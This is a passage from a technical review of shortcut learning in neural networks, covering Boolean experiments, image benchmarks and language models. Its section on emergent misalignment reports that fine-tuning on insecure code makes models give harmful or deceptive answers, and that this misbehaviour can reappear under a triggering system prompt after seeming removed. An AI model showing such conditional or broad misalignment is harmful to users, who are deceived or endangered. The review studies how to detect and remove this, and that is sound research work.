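At λ = 0.01 and γ_c = 2, the minority margin is 2 − 2.9 = −0.9, so the network still misclassifies the minority group even though it has partly learned the core feature. Minimising the loss of Qiu and colleagues at large γ_c gives a best γ_s of ½·ln((1−λ)/λ), half the starting value, as in the linear model of Nagarajan and colleagues. Qiu and colleagues instead write that the best γ_s goes to zero as γ_c goes to infinity.

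This calculation explains why the network keeps a strong shortcut, but not fully why it forgets a weak one, since the best γ_s halves at every λ. At λ = 0.4, the best γ_s is small from the beginning, so the network may need few shortcut neurons. However, the formula does not determine how many neurons carry the feature or how easily a new classifier can decode it.

### Why staircases do not have two clear phases

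With parities of degrees 4 and 10 at λ = 0.1, the network learns the features in the expected order. Its predictions first match the shortcut almost perfectly and are uncorrelated with the core feature, which it learns only later. With staircases of degrees 7 and 14 at the same λ, the network learns parts of both features at once, starting with the short products in each and then moving on to longer ones.

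The initial correlations explain much of the difference. Each product in a staircase of degree 7 has a correlation of 0.31 with the staircase's output. At λ = 0.1, its correlation with the label is 0.8 times as large, or 0.25. Each product in the core staircase of degree 14 has a correlation of 0.21 with the label. The network therefore starts with a single coordinate from each feature, and the two are almost equally useful. The core feature takes longer to learn fully because it has more steps, but the network does not start learning it much later.

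The core staircase's first coordinate becomes the more useful of the two when λ is above about 0.165. This is close to 0.2, where learning starts to slow down, so the initial gradients may explain the threshold for staircases even though they do not for parities. However, a staircase of even degree is unbalanced because ties count as positive. At degree 14, the label is +1 for about 60% of inputs, so a network can also reduce its loss slightly by favouring positive answers.

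Because of this overlap, the network may never reach a point in training where it has learned the shortcut but nothing of the core feature. Debiasing methods that identify the minority group from an early model's mistakes depend on such a point. A staircase is arguably more like a natural core feature, such as the shape of a bird, than a parity is, because a network can partly recognise the natural feature from simpler parts. Qiu and colleagues also find that loss curves for staircases look more like those for real data than loss curves for parities do.

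### Other optimisers and architectures

The shortcut's lead over the core feature also depends on the optimiser. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, trained networks on the same Boolean dataset and found that they learned the core feature better with Adam, a widely used alternative to SGD. Adam divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient. Its first update depends only on the gradient's sign, so weights with small and large gradients move equally far. This removes the shortcut's 16-fold advantage in step size, although Adam also enlarges updates that come from noise.

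For a simpler problem with Gaussian clusters, Vasudeva and colleagues prove that gradient descent learns a linear rule based on one coordinate, while a version of Adam without momentum learns a nonlinear rule based on two. The proofs assume a fixed second layer and a linear loss, so the experiments are more relevant to the networks discussed here.

Architecture also affects which features a network learns. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained fully connected networks and transformers on data with one or more noisy parities, each computed on about half the coordinates in its own block. Block length sets the difficulty of a parity, and noise sets how often it agrees with the label. Transformers handled noisy features better than fully connected networks did but struggled to learn complex features, even highly predictive ones. Fully connected networks were better at learning complex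 features, and they improved steadily with more data. A transformer might therefore take longer than a fully connected network to move beyond a simple shortcut when the core feature is complex.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters and used different learning rates and regularisation. Paren also found that, with a fixed number of training steps, more distinct examples could make transformers learn more slowly and end up less accurate. Online training, which never reuses an example, may therefore lengthen the delay for a transformer, even though it prevents memorisation.

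### How these results fit with the XOR theorem

These networks succeed at λ = 0.01, which seems to conflict with LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem that the shortcut dominates when λ is well below 1/log d. The theorem is about very large d and doesn't apply exactly at d = 20, but 0.01 is still well below 1/log 20, which is about 0.33. The main difference between the experiments and the theorem is the length of training.

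The theorem covers only about the first log(d)/η steps, whereas Qiu and colleagues kept training until the core feature appeared, so the same network could produce both results. For XOR data with d = 100 and λ = 0.01, the idealised catch-up formula gives about 1,900 steps, while the phases the proof covers last only a few hundred.

The theorem also lets λ shrink as d grows. In the idealised dynamics, the core feature's growth rate after the network has learned the shortcut is roughly 2λ·ln(1/λ) for small λ, which goes to zero with λ. If λ shrinks as d grows, the catch-up time therefore grows faster than log(d)/η, and a network stopped at the theorem's time falls further short of learning XOR as d grows. If λ is fixed, training for a constant multiple of the theorem's time may be enough to learn XOR.

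The abstract of the published version of *Complexity Matters* summarises Qiu and colleagues' experiments in four main findings. LaBonte and Muthukumar say their results support all four, but the support is stronger for some than for others.

| Finding from the Boolean experiments | Support in the XOR paper |
|---|---|
| Simpler or more strongly correlated shortcuts slow the core feature | Proof for a linear shortcut and an XOR core feature |
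| Shortcut and core learning are not always separate phases | Implied by the earliest phase of the proof; simulations at larger λ |
| The network keeps the shortcut after learning the core feature | Simulations only |
| Separate subnetworks learn the two features | Simulations only |

The proof of the first finding shows that one shortcut suppresses one core feature, XOR. It doesn't compare simpler shortcuts with harder ones, but the Boolean experiments do.

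Support for the second finding is weaker. In the proof, the core weights can grow during the first phase because the shortcut is not yet suppressing them, but they stay close to their starting size and barely affect the predictions. In the staircase experiments, the network uses part of the core feature while it is still learning the shortcut. This cannot happen with a linear shortcut and an XOR core feature, because XOR has no simpler part that predicts the label.

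Extending the proof to a fixed λ would require following many neurons as they specialise. The second phase of LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof relies on examples in the same group having nearly equal margins, which they expect not to hold in that case. They suggest studying the limit of an infinitely wide network and tracking how the whole distribution of neurons changes. This analysis would have to show that the two subnetworks stay separate. Qiu and colleagues assume this in their theory and consider it especially hard to prove.

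## Training curves of image networks

The theory and the Boolean experiments suggest that an image network should learn the shortcut first, learn the core feature more slowly because of it, and catch up on the core feature later if there are enough minority examples. Checking these predictions requires repeatedly evaluating the network, as it trains, on images in which the two features disagree.

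In 2020, Shah and colleagues reported in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that networks can ignore a complex feature when a simple one is enough to predict the label. According to Qiu and colleagues, Shah's group measured simplicity by the number of linear segments needed to separate the classes. The earlier calculations give the same result when the simple feature always agrees with the label. In that case λ is zero. A fully learned shortcut multiplies the core feature's gradient by 4λ(1−λ), which is then also zero, so the core feature never catches up.

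Hermann and Lampinen's *What shapes feature representations?* studied which features stay decodable, using the same approach as the decoded correlation in the Boolean experiments.

### Waterbirds and Domino images

Qiu and colleagues tracked both features in ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on Waterbirds and on Domino images, which come from Shah and colleagues. A Domino image joins two pictures. In the standard version, one picture shows a truck or a car and determines the label, while the other shows something simpler and agrees with the label in 95% of examples (λ = 0.05). They trained some networks from random weights and others from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

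After each epoch, they measured how well the predictions correlated with each feature on balanced images, where a correlation of c means an accuracy of (1 + c)/2. On Waterbirds, an epoch was 500 images, so they took about ten measurements per pass through the training set. They also gave extra weight to the rarer label, so that an undertrained network gained little by favouring landbirds. This weighting removes one of the two complications in Sagawa and colleagues' single-pass result.

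For Waterbirds, coloured digits and the standard Domino images, Qiu and colleagues report that the network learns the shortcut early and the core feature later, as it does for parities. They also compared three Domino shortcuts, which were, in order of difficulty, telling a handwritten 0 from a 1, a 7 from a 9, and a dress from a coat. Harder shortcuts did less damage to final performance, as in the Boolean experiments.

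The two phases did not separate in a harder version, in which the core feature was cat or dog and the shortcut was truck or car. A network trained on balanced data reached a core correlation of 0.70, or 85% accuracy. At λ = 0.05 the core correlation was only 0.375, or about 69% accuracy. A shortcut can therefore do a lot of harm even if the network never goes through a stage where it has learned only the shortcut. This matches the staircase experiments, in which the network learned parts of both features together.

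The slowdown is harder to measure on the Domino images because the core correlation stayed well below 0.9, short of the 0.95 that Qiu and colleagues used as the end point in the Boolean experiments. The correlation stayed low partly because there are only 10,000 pictures of trucks and cars. The lower final accuracy is consistent with slower learning, but it could also come from memorising the roughly 500 minority images at λ = 0.05.

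The curves also depend heavily on the starting weights. With random weights, the network never learned to recognise the birds in Waterbirds. Pretrained networks had mostly learned this core feature before training on Waterbirds began, so their decoded core correlation was very high from the start. Their correlation with the shortcut stayed lower throughout training, and the difficulty of the shortcut and the value of λ had surprisingly little effect on them. Neither case resembles the theory, in which a network starts from random weights and learns the core feature after the shortcut.

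Fazla and Hashemi measured the network's response to each feature more directly on Waterbirds. They separated the bird from its background by hand and, every few epochs, recorded the network's average prediction for the whole image, the bird alone and the background alone. The network fitted the background first. They used only landbirds on land, so these curves do not show when the bird begins to outweigh a background that contradicts it. A weak response to the isolated bird may also be partly due to the lack of similar images in the training set.

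### Coloured digits

Li and colleagues found the clearest change from shortcut to core feature on Colored-MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits with added colour. In their version, digits 0 to 4 have one label and digits 5 to 9 the other, and colour agrees with the label in 90% of examples (λ = 0.1). The digit always determines the label, so label noise cannot justify a network's use of colour, whereas it could in the coloured-digit experiment of Pezeshki and colleagues.

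The network learned colour rapidly, and the digit became dominant only later. To measure reliance on colour, Li and colleagues took pairs of images that share a colour but not a digit class, and pairs that share a digit class but not a colour. Their shortcut bias averages how often the network wrongly gives the same label to both images in the first kind of pair and how often it wrongly gives different labels to those in the second. It is 1 for a network that uses only colour and 0 for one that uses only the digit. Unlike average accuracy, it does not depend on how common minority examples are.

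They attribute colour's early lead to its larger share of the variance between images. The difference between the average red and average green images accounts for 25.43% of the total variance, and the difference between the average images of the two digit classes accounts for 16.61%. This comparison greatly understates colour's advantage. The digit classes also differ in colour because of the spurious correlation, which is 1 − 2λ = 0.8. Even if digit shape had no effect on the average image, this colour difference would account for 0.8² × 25.43% ≈ 16.3% of the total variance. Almost all of the variance attributed to the digits therefore comes from colour. In the linear model of Jain and colleagues, a network learns directions with more variance faster, so the model would predict the order seen in these curves.

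Adding random noise to the pixels strengthened the shortcut, although the noise carried no information about the label. This may be partly because a network can average colour over hundreds of pixels, whereas the digit class depends on how particular pixels are arranged. Li and colleagues make the related argument that noise of a given strength can completely obscure a weak feature in the leading directions of the data while leaving a stronger one visible.

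Smaller batches reduced the shortcut bias at different noise levels. This agrees with the game-theoretic analysis, but the larger number of updates could also be responsible, as in the comparison with full-batch training. The curves are therefore stronger evidence for the effect of batch size than for the proposed explanation.

The learning rate may also affect whether the shortcut persists. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) describes an experiment that tracked the last-layer filters of ResNet-18, a smaller convolutional network, on Colored-MNIST. At several points in training, the experimenters classified each filter as more selective for the class or for the shortcut, and checked how many of each type stayed that way until the end. Based on the results, they dropped the assumption that the shortcut subnetwork is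 stable.

In a fully connected network trained at a learning rate of 0.1, they saw a neuron's reliance on the shortcut build up and then drop after a single large update. They think misclassified minority examples probably caused such updates. Qiu and colleagues instead assume in their theory that the shortcut subnetwork stays at its best output once it has learned the feature. Each description could be right for its own setting, because Qiu and colleagues used a learning rate of only 0.003 on coloured digits. Any theory that replaces the updates with a smooth average would also describe large, sudden corrections poorly.

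### Sub-populations whose curves cross

Jain and colleagues looked for the crossing between sub-populations that their linear model predicts. Their MNIST experiment keeps the theory's online SGD and squared loss but replaces the linear classifier with a two-layer ReLU network of 200 hidden neurons. Digits 0 to 4 form one sub-population and digits 5 to 9 the other. The network has to detect whether an image has been rotated, and the rotation angle differs between the two sub-populations.

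In one set of runs, the first sub-population supplied 10% of the images but had a standard deviation five times as large as the second's. The theory predicts that the first sub-population has the advantage early in training and the second has it at the end, because the second has the larger product of image share and relative standard deviation (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, compared with 0.1 × 1 = 0.1). The average curves from 100 runs crossed as predicted.

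In another set, Jain and colleagues rotated 30% of the images in one sub-population and 70% in the other. This makes the group of digits a shortcut for rotation, with λ = 0.3, and the theory then predicts an additional, earlier phase driven by the shortcut. The curves crossed twice, as predicted. However, the plots compare the two sub-populations rather than the majority and minority groups, so they do not show whether the network learned to use the group of digits before it learned to detect rotation.

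For CIFAR-10, Jain and colleagues divided eight classes into two sub-populations, one brighter on average than the other, and used brightness in place of variance. The network initially did better on the brighter images, but when the darker sub-population made up 80% of the data, it eventually did better on the darker ones. Changing this share had almost no effect on the curves until late in training, as the theory predicts. This is one of the few image experiments on when a property of the data begins to matter, although Jain and colleagues did not compare the time of the change with a calculated value.

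The evidence from CelebA is weaker. The experiments used a pretrained ResNet-18 and trained only an added final layer, so the network's internal features could not change. Each experiment used one facial attribute as the label and another to define the sub-populations, for instance youth as the label and blond hair as the grouping. The three pairs of attributes shown were chosen because their accuracy curves, averaged over four runs, cross. The curves for several other pairs do not. The results therefore show that the curves can cross on photographs of faces, but not how often they do.

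### Where the network represents each feature

The Boolean networks divided into neurons for the shortcut and neurons for the core feature. Qiu and colleagues looked for the same division in image networks by fitting one new final layer to predict the core feature and another to predict the shortcut, then listing the neurons with large weights in each. The last column below gives the overlap expected if both sets were chosen at random from the 2,048 neurons in the last hidden layer of ResNet-50.

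| Dataset | Core neurons | Shortcut neurons | In both sets | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 | 4.7 |
| Domino | 86 | 81 | 5 | 3.4 |
| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 | 9.7 |

The overlap is small but slightly larger than chance would produce, so it does not show that training pushed the features into different neurons, although Qiu and colleagues take it as evidence of two separate subnetworks. The counts show only that a classifier can read each feature from a small fraction of the layer. Removing the shared neurons is a better test of whether the features depend on each other. It lowered the decoded core correlation on Waterbirds from 0.834 to 0.779 and changed the other results by less than 0.04. The features are thus largely separable at the end of training, but this does not show when they became separable.

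In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured how much each part of a network contributes to the loss of accuracy. Earlier probing studies, including Hermann and Lampinen's, had measured what the layers encode but had not attributed errors to particular layers. Tsoy and Konstantinov tested two older convolutional networks (VGG-11 and ResNet-18), a more recent one (ConvNeXt-T) and a vision transformer (DeiT-Ti), all pretrained on ImageNet in the main results.

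The shortcuts were the background in Waterbirds, gender as a cue to hair colour in CelebA, and a small handwritten digit blended into the corner of each CIFAR-10 image. For each dataset, Tsoy and Konstantinov made a clean version, in which the shortcut does not predict the label, and replaced either 15/16 or 127/128 of its images with images in which the shortcut always predicts the label. Because half of the backgrounds in the clean Waterbirds images match the label by chance, these proportions correspond to λ ≈ 0.03 and λ ≈ 0.004. The table gives error rates on clean Waterbirds test images.

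| Network | Trained on clean data | λ ≈ 0.03 | λ ≈ 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.8% | 3.7% | 10.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 2.1% | 8.5% | 18.2% |
| DeiT-Ti | 2.0% | 9.4% | 19.9% |
| VGG-11 | 2.5% | 10.7% | 25.3% |

About half of the test images have mismatched backgrounds. Even if all of ResNet-18's errors at λ ≈ 0.004 were on those images, it would still classify about 64% of them correctly. At this λ, a training set the size of the original Waterbirds would contain only about 19 minority images, and the factor 4λ(1−λ) would make the network learn the core feature about 64 times more slowly. The network most likely does so well on mismatched images because it had already learned to recognise birds in pretraining.

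To find out which layers are responsible, Tsoy and Konstantinov divided each network into six blocks and trained some blocks on clean data and others on skewed data, in which the shortcut predicts the label. They trained the mixed network in parallel with an unmixed one, so that every block saw the same number of images and could adapt gradually to its neighbours. They then measured two effects, each as a share of the extra errors that the shortcut causes:

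- Spurious feature encoding is how many of these errors disappear when the early blocks learn from clean data but the later blocks still learn from skewed data.
- Core feature forgetting is how many of them remain when the early blocks learn from skewed data but the later blocks learn from clean data.

No single block accounted for either effect. In ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 images with strong digit watermarks, keeping only the fifth block clean removed 66% of the extra errors, the most of any block. The encoding shares of the six blocks, each tested alone, added up to 144%, while the forgetting shares added up to 11%. The harm therefore depends on how the blocks interact. One block trained on skewed data does little harm if all the others learn from clean data, because they can compensate.

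When one instead adds blocks from the input upwards, encoding is spread mostly over the intermediate blocks. The digit watermark entered the representation earlier than gender did, as expected for a simpler pattern. By contrast, the final linear layer alone accounted for 67% to 88% of the forgetting across all four networks and all three datasets at the stronger correlation. On Waterbirds, retraining this layer of ResNet-18 on clean data would leave only 33% of the extra errors, or about 5 percentage points. Most of what Tsoy and Konstantinov call forgetting is thus a failure to use core information that the last hidden layer still contains.

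The account in which a network first encodes the shortcut and then forgets the core feature describes the order of the layers. It is based on measurements of trained networks, so it is not evidence about which process happens first during training. Networks trained from random weights differed in that their first layer began to help encode the shortcut.

### Growth laws and predicted times

None of these image studies fitted a growth law to the strength of a feature or compared a predicted catch-up time with a measured one. The order in which networks learn features is often visible, but it would be the same under exponential growth, the sudden growth of cubic neurons, or the steady approach to a limit in a linear model.

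Accuracy is also a poor measure of how sharp a transition is, because a prediction changes only when its margin crosses zero. In the XOR model, minority examples have similar margins, so minority accuracy can jump while the core weight grows smoothly. Margins vary more in photographs, so accuracy would rise more gradually even if the growth law changed abruptly. Measuring the average margin on minority images would avoid both problems.

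Researchers could test the timing by training the same network from random weights at λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.05. Once the network has learned the shortcut, the calculation for squared loss predicts that the core feature will grow about 1.9 times more slowly at the smaller λ. The simplified dynamics of LaBonte and Muthukumar predict a factor of about 1.4, because a stronger shortcut also enlarges the second-layer weights in their model.

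### Reasons why image networks may depart from the theory

Pretraining is probably the largest difference. In the catch-up formula, the waiting time depends on the logarithm of the core weight's starting size, which pretraining makes much larger. Fine-tuning experiments therefore show how a network comes to rely on some features over others when it has largely learned them already. Studying how it first learns the core feature would require training from random weights on far more images than Waterbirds contains.

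Image networks also train on the same images repeatedly, unlike the networks in the XOR theorem, which don't reuse their data. Memorising the minority images could therefore stop the core feature from catching up, as it probably did in many of the parity runs on a fixed training set.

The choice of optimiser also makes comparisons harder. Qiu and colleagues by default used Adam for Domino images but SGD for Waterbirds, Colored-MNIST and the Boolean data, so differences between these curves may come from the optimiser rather than the data. In Boolean experiments by Vasudeva and colleagues with a one-coordinate shortcut and λ = 0.1, networks trained with either optimiser learned the shortcut early. Those trained with SGD then learned some of the core feature but kept the shortcut in their representation, while those trained with Adam soon forgot the shortcut. Jain and colleagues still saw two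 crossings with Adam, though on synthetic data. For the pretrained image networks, Tsoy and Konstantinov found that the optimiser explained 33.5% of the variation in where forgetting occurs, more than the dataset, the architecture or λ did.

A photograph can contain several shortcuts at once. Li and colleagues acknowledge this but analyse only one, and the experiments with artificial shortcuts also vary one at a time. Suppose two shortcuts each agree with the label in 90% of examples and make independent errors. Once a network has combined them in the best way under logistic loss, the core feature's gradient is about 22% of its original size, compared with 36% for one shortcut. The second shortcut therefore increases the slowdown from 2.8 times to 4.6 times. If the network learns the two shortcuts at different times, learning of the core feature will slow down in two stages, and a curve fitted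 with a single λ will give the wrong catch-up time.

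## Shortcuts in language models

Most studies of shortcuts in language models test only the finished model, so they can show that it uses a cue but not when it began to. Fewer studies evaluate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Only the results of these checkpoint studies can be compared with the phases that the theory predicts.

### Sentence patterns as cues to the subject

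In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models link a sentence's grammatical pattern to its subject domain. They fine-tuned the openly published OLMo-2 language models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 statements relating two entities, such as a place and its country. Each type of relation always appeared in its own grammatical pattern, defined as a sequence of parts of speech.

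Shaib and colleagues then kept the entities but changed the rest of the prompt by substituting words, using the pattern of a relation from another domain, or both. The table gives the accuracy of the instruction-tuned 13-billion-parameter model.

| Wording of the prompt | Pattern from the same domain | Pattern from another domain |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
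| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.84 | 0.50 |

With the original wording, another domain's pattern lowers accuracy by 0.54 for the largest model, 0.41 for the middle one and 0.51 for the smallest, so larger models are not clearly more robust. Within a domain, antonyms barely lower accuracy, although they change the prompt's meaning.

However, grammar alone cannot explain these results. Replacing words with random ones of the same part of speech preserves the grammatical pattern, yet accuracy falls to 0.13. The models may have learned particular phrases instead. The prompts are also deliberately vague, stating only that two entities are related. For a person with both a birthplace and an occupation, the pattern may be the only clue to which one is the expected answer, so using it is not clearly a mistake.

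Results were mixed for models that Shaib and colleagues had not fine-tuned. When the models classified the sentiment of tweets, with synonyms substituted, a pattern from another domain lowered the accuracy of OLMo-2-7B from 0.85 to 0.48 but left that of Llama-4-Maverick, a larger model from Meta, at 0.33.

### Removing cues from text

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In MNLI, a standard dataset for this task, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) point out in *UNMASK* that such a correlation doesn't show that a trained model uses the word, and they propose a test for whether it does.

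Ravuru and Srivastava ask a language model to suggest cues, each written as a short program that checks whether a text contains the cue. They keep the cues that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data. They then check whether the classifier still tends to predict that label when the cue is present but the example has a different label. For the cues that remain, they have a language model rewrite texts to remove the cue without changing the correct answer, then measure how far the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

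By this test, BERT uses nine of ten cues and RoBERTa uses six, including negation and word overlap between premise and hypothesis. Both are pretrained text models that Ravuru and Srivastava had trained further on MNLI. Cues for contradiction that affected BERT did not affect RoBERTa, so the correlation in the data does not by itself determine what a model relies on. The test did not find sentiment classifiers using any cues.

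The test's weak point is the rewriting. When a text contains several cues, the default procedure removes them together, so the effect credited to one cue may come from another. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran a stricter version that removes one cue and keeps the rest, but only on a dataset of toxic comments. The count of nine out of ten is also weak evidence of how strongly BERT relies on each cue, because a cue qualifies if removing it has a statistically significant effect above a set minimum.

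### Shortcuts followed through pretraining

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest match to the predicted order. Chan and colleagues asked models questions such as which of two countries is larger. A model can choose the country mentioned more often in its training data, the country in a particular position in the prompt, or the country with the larger area, which is the correct answer. At each checkpoint, they fitted a regression that predicts the model's choices from frequency, position and area, and measured how much accuracy the regression lost when each one was left out.

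They trained models with 163 million parameters from random weights, on ordinary text mixed with a small share of correctly solved comparisons.

| Share of solved comparisons | Frequency | Position | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% or 0.01% | peaks at step 200, fades by step 1,000 | dominates until the end | never emerges |
| 0.1% | same | dominates for a shorter time | emerges around step 2,500 |
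| 1% | same | no separate phase | emerges within 1,000 steps |

As in the theory, the models learn an easy cue first and the correct rule later, and they learn the rule sooner when more of the data supports it. The share of solved comparisons therefore acts somewhat like λ. The models with 0.01% solved comparisons might also have learned the rule eventually, since a long delay could look like a failure in the Boolean experiments.

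How frequency competes with the correct rule is less clear. Across countries, log area and log number of mentions have a correlation of 0.62. If both are roughly normally distributed, the country with more mentions is larger in about 71% of random pairs, which corresponds to λ ≈ 0.29. At that value, the earlier calculation for squared loss predicts that the shortcut slows learning of the correct rule by a factor of only 1.2.

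Chan and colleagues found that the correct rule emerged earliest when they made all countries about equally common in both the text and the comparisons. The frequency phase then nearly disappeared. But this change also gave the model more examples of rare countries, which could help it learn their areas even if no shortcut had been delaying it. It also required choosing different documents, which may differ in more than how often they mention each country.

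They then examined published checkpoints of OLMo-2, whose training data had no added comparisons. At all four sizes, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, frequency came before position. Only the two largest models learned to compare areas. The 13-billion-parameter model did so after about 1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion.

Neither early phase fits the theory's definition of a shortcut well. At the first checkpoint of the largest model, frequency was the best predictor of the model's answers in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine versions where the correct answer is the entity with the smaller value, and the more frequent entity is usually wrong. The model probably tended to predict common names in general, whereas the shortcut in the XOR model grows only because it predicts the label. Position doesn't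 predict the correct answer in the test, because each pair appears in both orders. Chan and colleagues do not settle what causes the position phase.

The frequency bias also never disappeared. Late in training, the small models were still more accurate when the correct answer was the more frequent entity. The regression measures how important each property is relative to the others, so a falling curve doesn't show that the cue itself has weakened. In Jain and colleagues' linear model, too, the shortcut's weight stayed constant while its share of the classifier shrank.

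In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a curve that looks more like the one predicted for a minority group. They gave models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", where the shortcut is to name something associated with amphibians, such as a frog. During the pretraining of OLMo-2, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply, then rose and levelled off. The theory predicts this pattern if the shortcut grows first and the core feature catches up. The recovery was weak, however, and the finished model got 54.0% of negated prompts right, compared with 96.3% of the same prompts without the negation.

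Zhou and colleagues looked for the shortcut in finished models by blocking later layers from moving information from earlier words to the end of the prompt. This raised OLMo-2's accuracy on negated prompts to 68.7%. The result supports their view that later layers override a correct treatment of negation, but the intervention blocks all the information those layers carry to the end of the prompt, not only the shortcut. The 68.7% is also the best result over all choices of where to start blocking, so it may overstate the gain. The main evidence that the shortcut forms early is the accuracy curve.

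None of these pretraining studies fits a growth law or predicts when the correct rule should appear.

### Curves from fine-tuning

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) tracked majority and minority training examples while fine-tuning BERT on MNLI and on a set of online comments. Accuracy on the minority examples became high only towards the end of training. As with Waterbirds, part of this late gain may be memorisation. The trained model was right on 84.9% of ordinary MNLI test examples but only 62.4% of examples in HANS, a test set in which word overlap is misleading.

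*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) studied a planted shortcut in a model that reasons with internal vectors instead of words. The model was fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions, 75% of which had C as the correct answer. Over the epochs of fine-tuning, C's share of its wrong answers rose to about 70%, compared with roughly 30% for the original model. This shows the model increasingly relying on the shortcut, but does not separately measure the core feature.

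The strength of a correlation does not reliably predict the harm it does. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three fine-tuning methods with a spurious cue in 10% or 90% of the data. The stronger correlation often but not always reduced performance. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents trained by reinforcement learning to use a search engine and a code interpreter. A cue planted in factual questions later caused many unnecessary searches on maths problems. A cue planted in maths problems, with the same group imbalance, caused almost no unnecessary use of code on one set of factual questions and a small increase on another.

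### Emergent misalignment as a shortcut

Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions, an effect that Betley and colleagues (2025) reported and called emergent misalignment. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) explains it as shortcut learning. The code came from a model instructed to hide vulnerabilities, so every example combines the task with the persona of a malicious programmer. Fine-tuning strengthens both, and the persona then affects answers on other topics. The paper cites in support a control experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which similar code with an educational purpose did not cause misalignment.

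Unlike the earlier shortcuts, which are properties of the input, this one is a trait of the answers the model learns to give. There is also no minority group, because every example of the task includes the persona.

To test their account, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a coding model with 32 billion parameters using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small added update to each of many weight matrices. From each update, they extracted the strongest component, a matrix uvᵀ built from two unit vectors. They then discarded the updates and fine-tuned again, removing that component from every gradient g:

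g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ · uvᵀ

They prove that this component approximates the persona under certain assumptions. The persona must push the weights in the same direction in every example, with average strength α, while the task's average push, of size m, is spread over r directions. The overlap between the component and the persona's direction is then at least

1 − 2m/(α√r)

apart from an error that shrinks as the number of examples grows. For α = 5m and r = 25, this is 0.92. The theorem thus assumes from the outset that the persona pushes harder than the task.

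| Fine-tuning method | Misaligned, incoherent answers excluded | Misaligned, all answers | Insecure code written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| Component removed, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| Component removed, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

The original model wrote insecure code 39.9% of the time, so the modified training still taught the model most of the task. The fall from 59.1% to zero is larger than the fall from 4.0% because the first count includes incoherent answers, so much of what the method removed was incoherence.

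The result shows that the component contributes to misalignment, but not that it represents a persona. Removing the strongest part of any update may simply limit how much fine-tuning changes the model's general behaviour. Removing a different component of similar size would test this, but the main comparisons don't include this control.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises another explanation, that the model becomes broadly misaligned because this is an easier way to fit the data than becoming misaligned only on the task. On this view, general misalignment is a more stable solution, has a lower loss, and is favoured by pretraining. The 92.3% result shows that the model can learn the task without much broad misalignment, but it doesn't show which solution is easier to reach.

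Some misalignment may also have gone undetected, because the zeros come from repeated answers to eight standard questions. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), further training on 10,000 harmless examples brought the rate of misaligned answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o close to zero on such questions. When the experimenters added a system prompt about coding that resembled the original training data, misaligned answers returned on two of the eight.

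Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also tried the method on real text, using financial advice from Reddit in which 70% of the documents leaned politically right. The method cut the model's rightward shift on unrelated topics by more than half. The model's financial advice scored 0.99 for quality with the method and 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning, both below its score of 1.69 before any fine-tuning.

Checkpoints suggest that models learn most of the task before the shortcut appears. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models had on average completed 93% of their learning of insecure code before misalignment appeared. This is hard to reconcile with the persona having a stronger influence on training than the task. The persona may, however, grow early in the weights but affect unrelated answers only once it is strong enough. The measurement would miss this early growth because it counts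 misalignment only when the difference from a control model is statistically significant. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found a similar order across models trained on different data mixtures. As the share of incorrect code increased, vulnerable code appeared slightly before broad misalignment.

Evidence for a sudden transition is also weak. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, the safe advice seemed to restore alignment almost immediately and to protect the model against later risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer, and when they matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again. The LoRA weights changed direction suddenly around step 200 of the first stage but not in later stages. Such changes did not consistently coincide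 with changes in behaviour.

### Assumptions that fail in language models

The XOR theorem assumes one core feature and one shortcut, but language models can use several shortcuts. The models of Chan and colleagues used two heuristics in succession before learning the correct rule, and BERT used at least nine cues at once. When there are several shortcuts, as in some photographs, no single λ describes how learning of the core feature slows down.

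Pretraining starts from random weights, but fine-tuning does not. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, Gui and Ji (2025) argue that correlations learned in pretraining carry over into later predictions. They derive this from an assumed causal model rather than from training curves. If they are right, a model can already favour a cue when fine-tuning begins, whatever the value of λ in the fine-tuning data. This might explain why BERT and RoBERTa differ.

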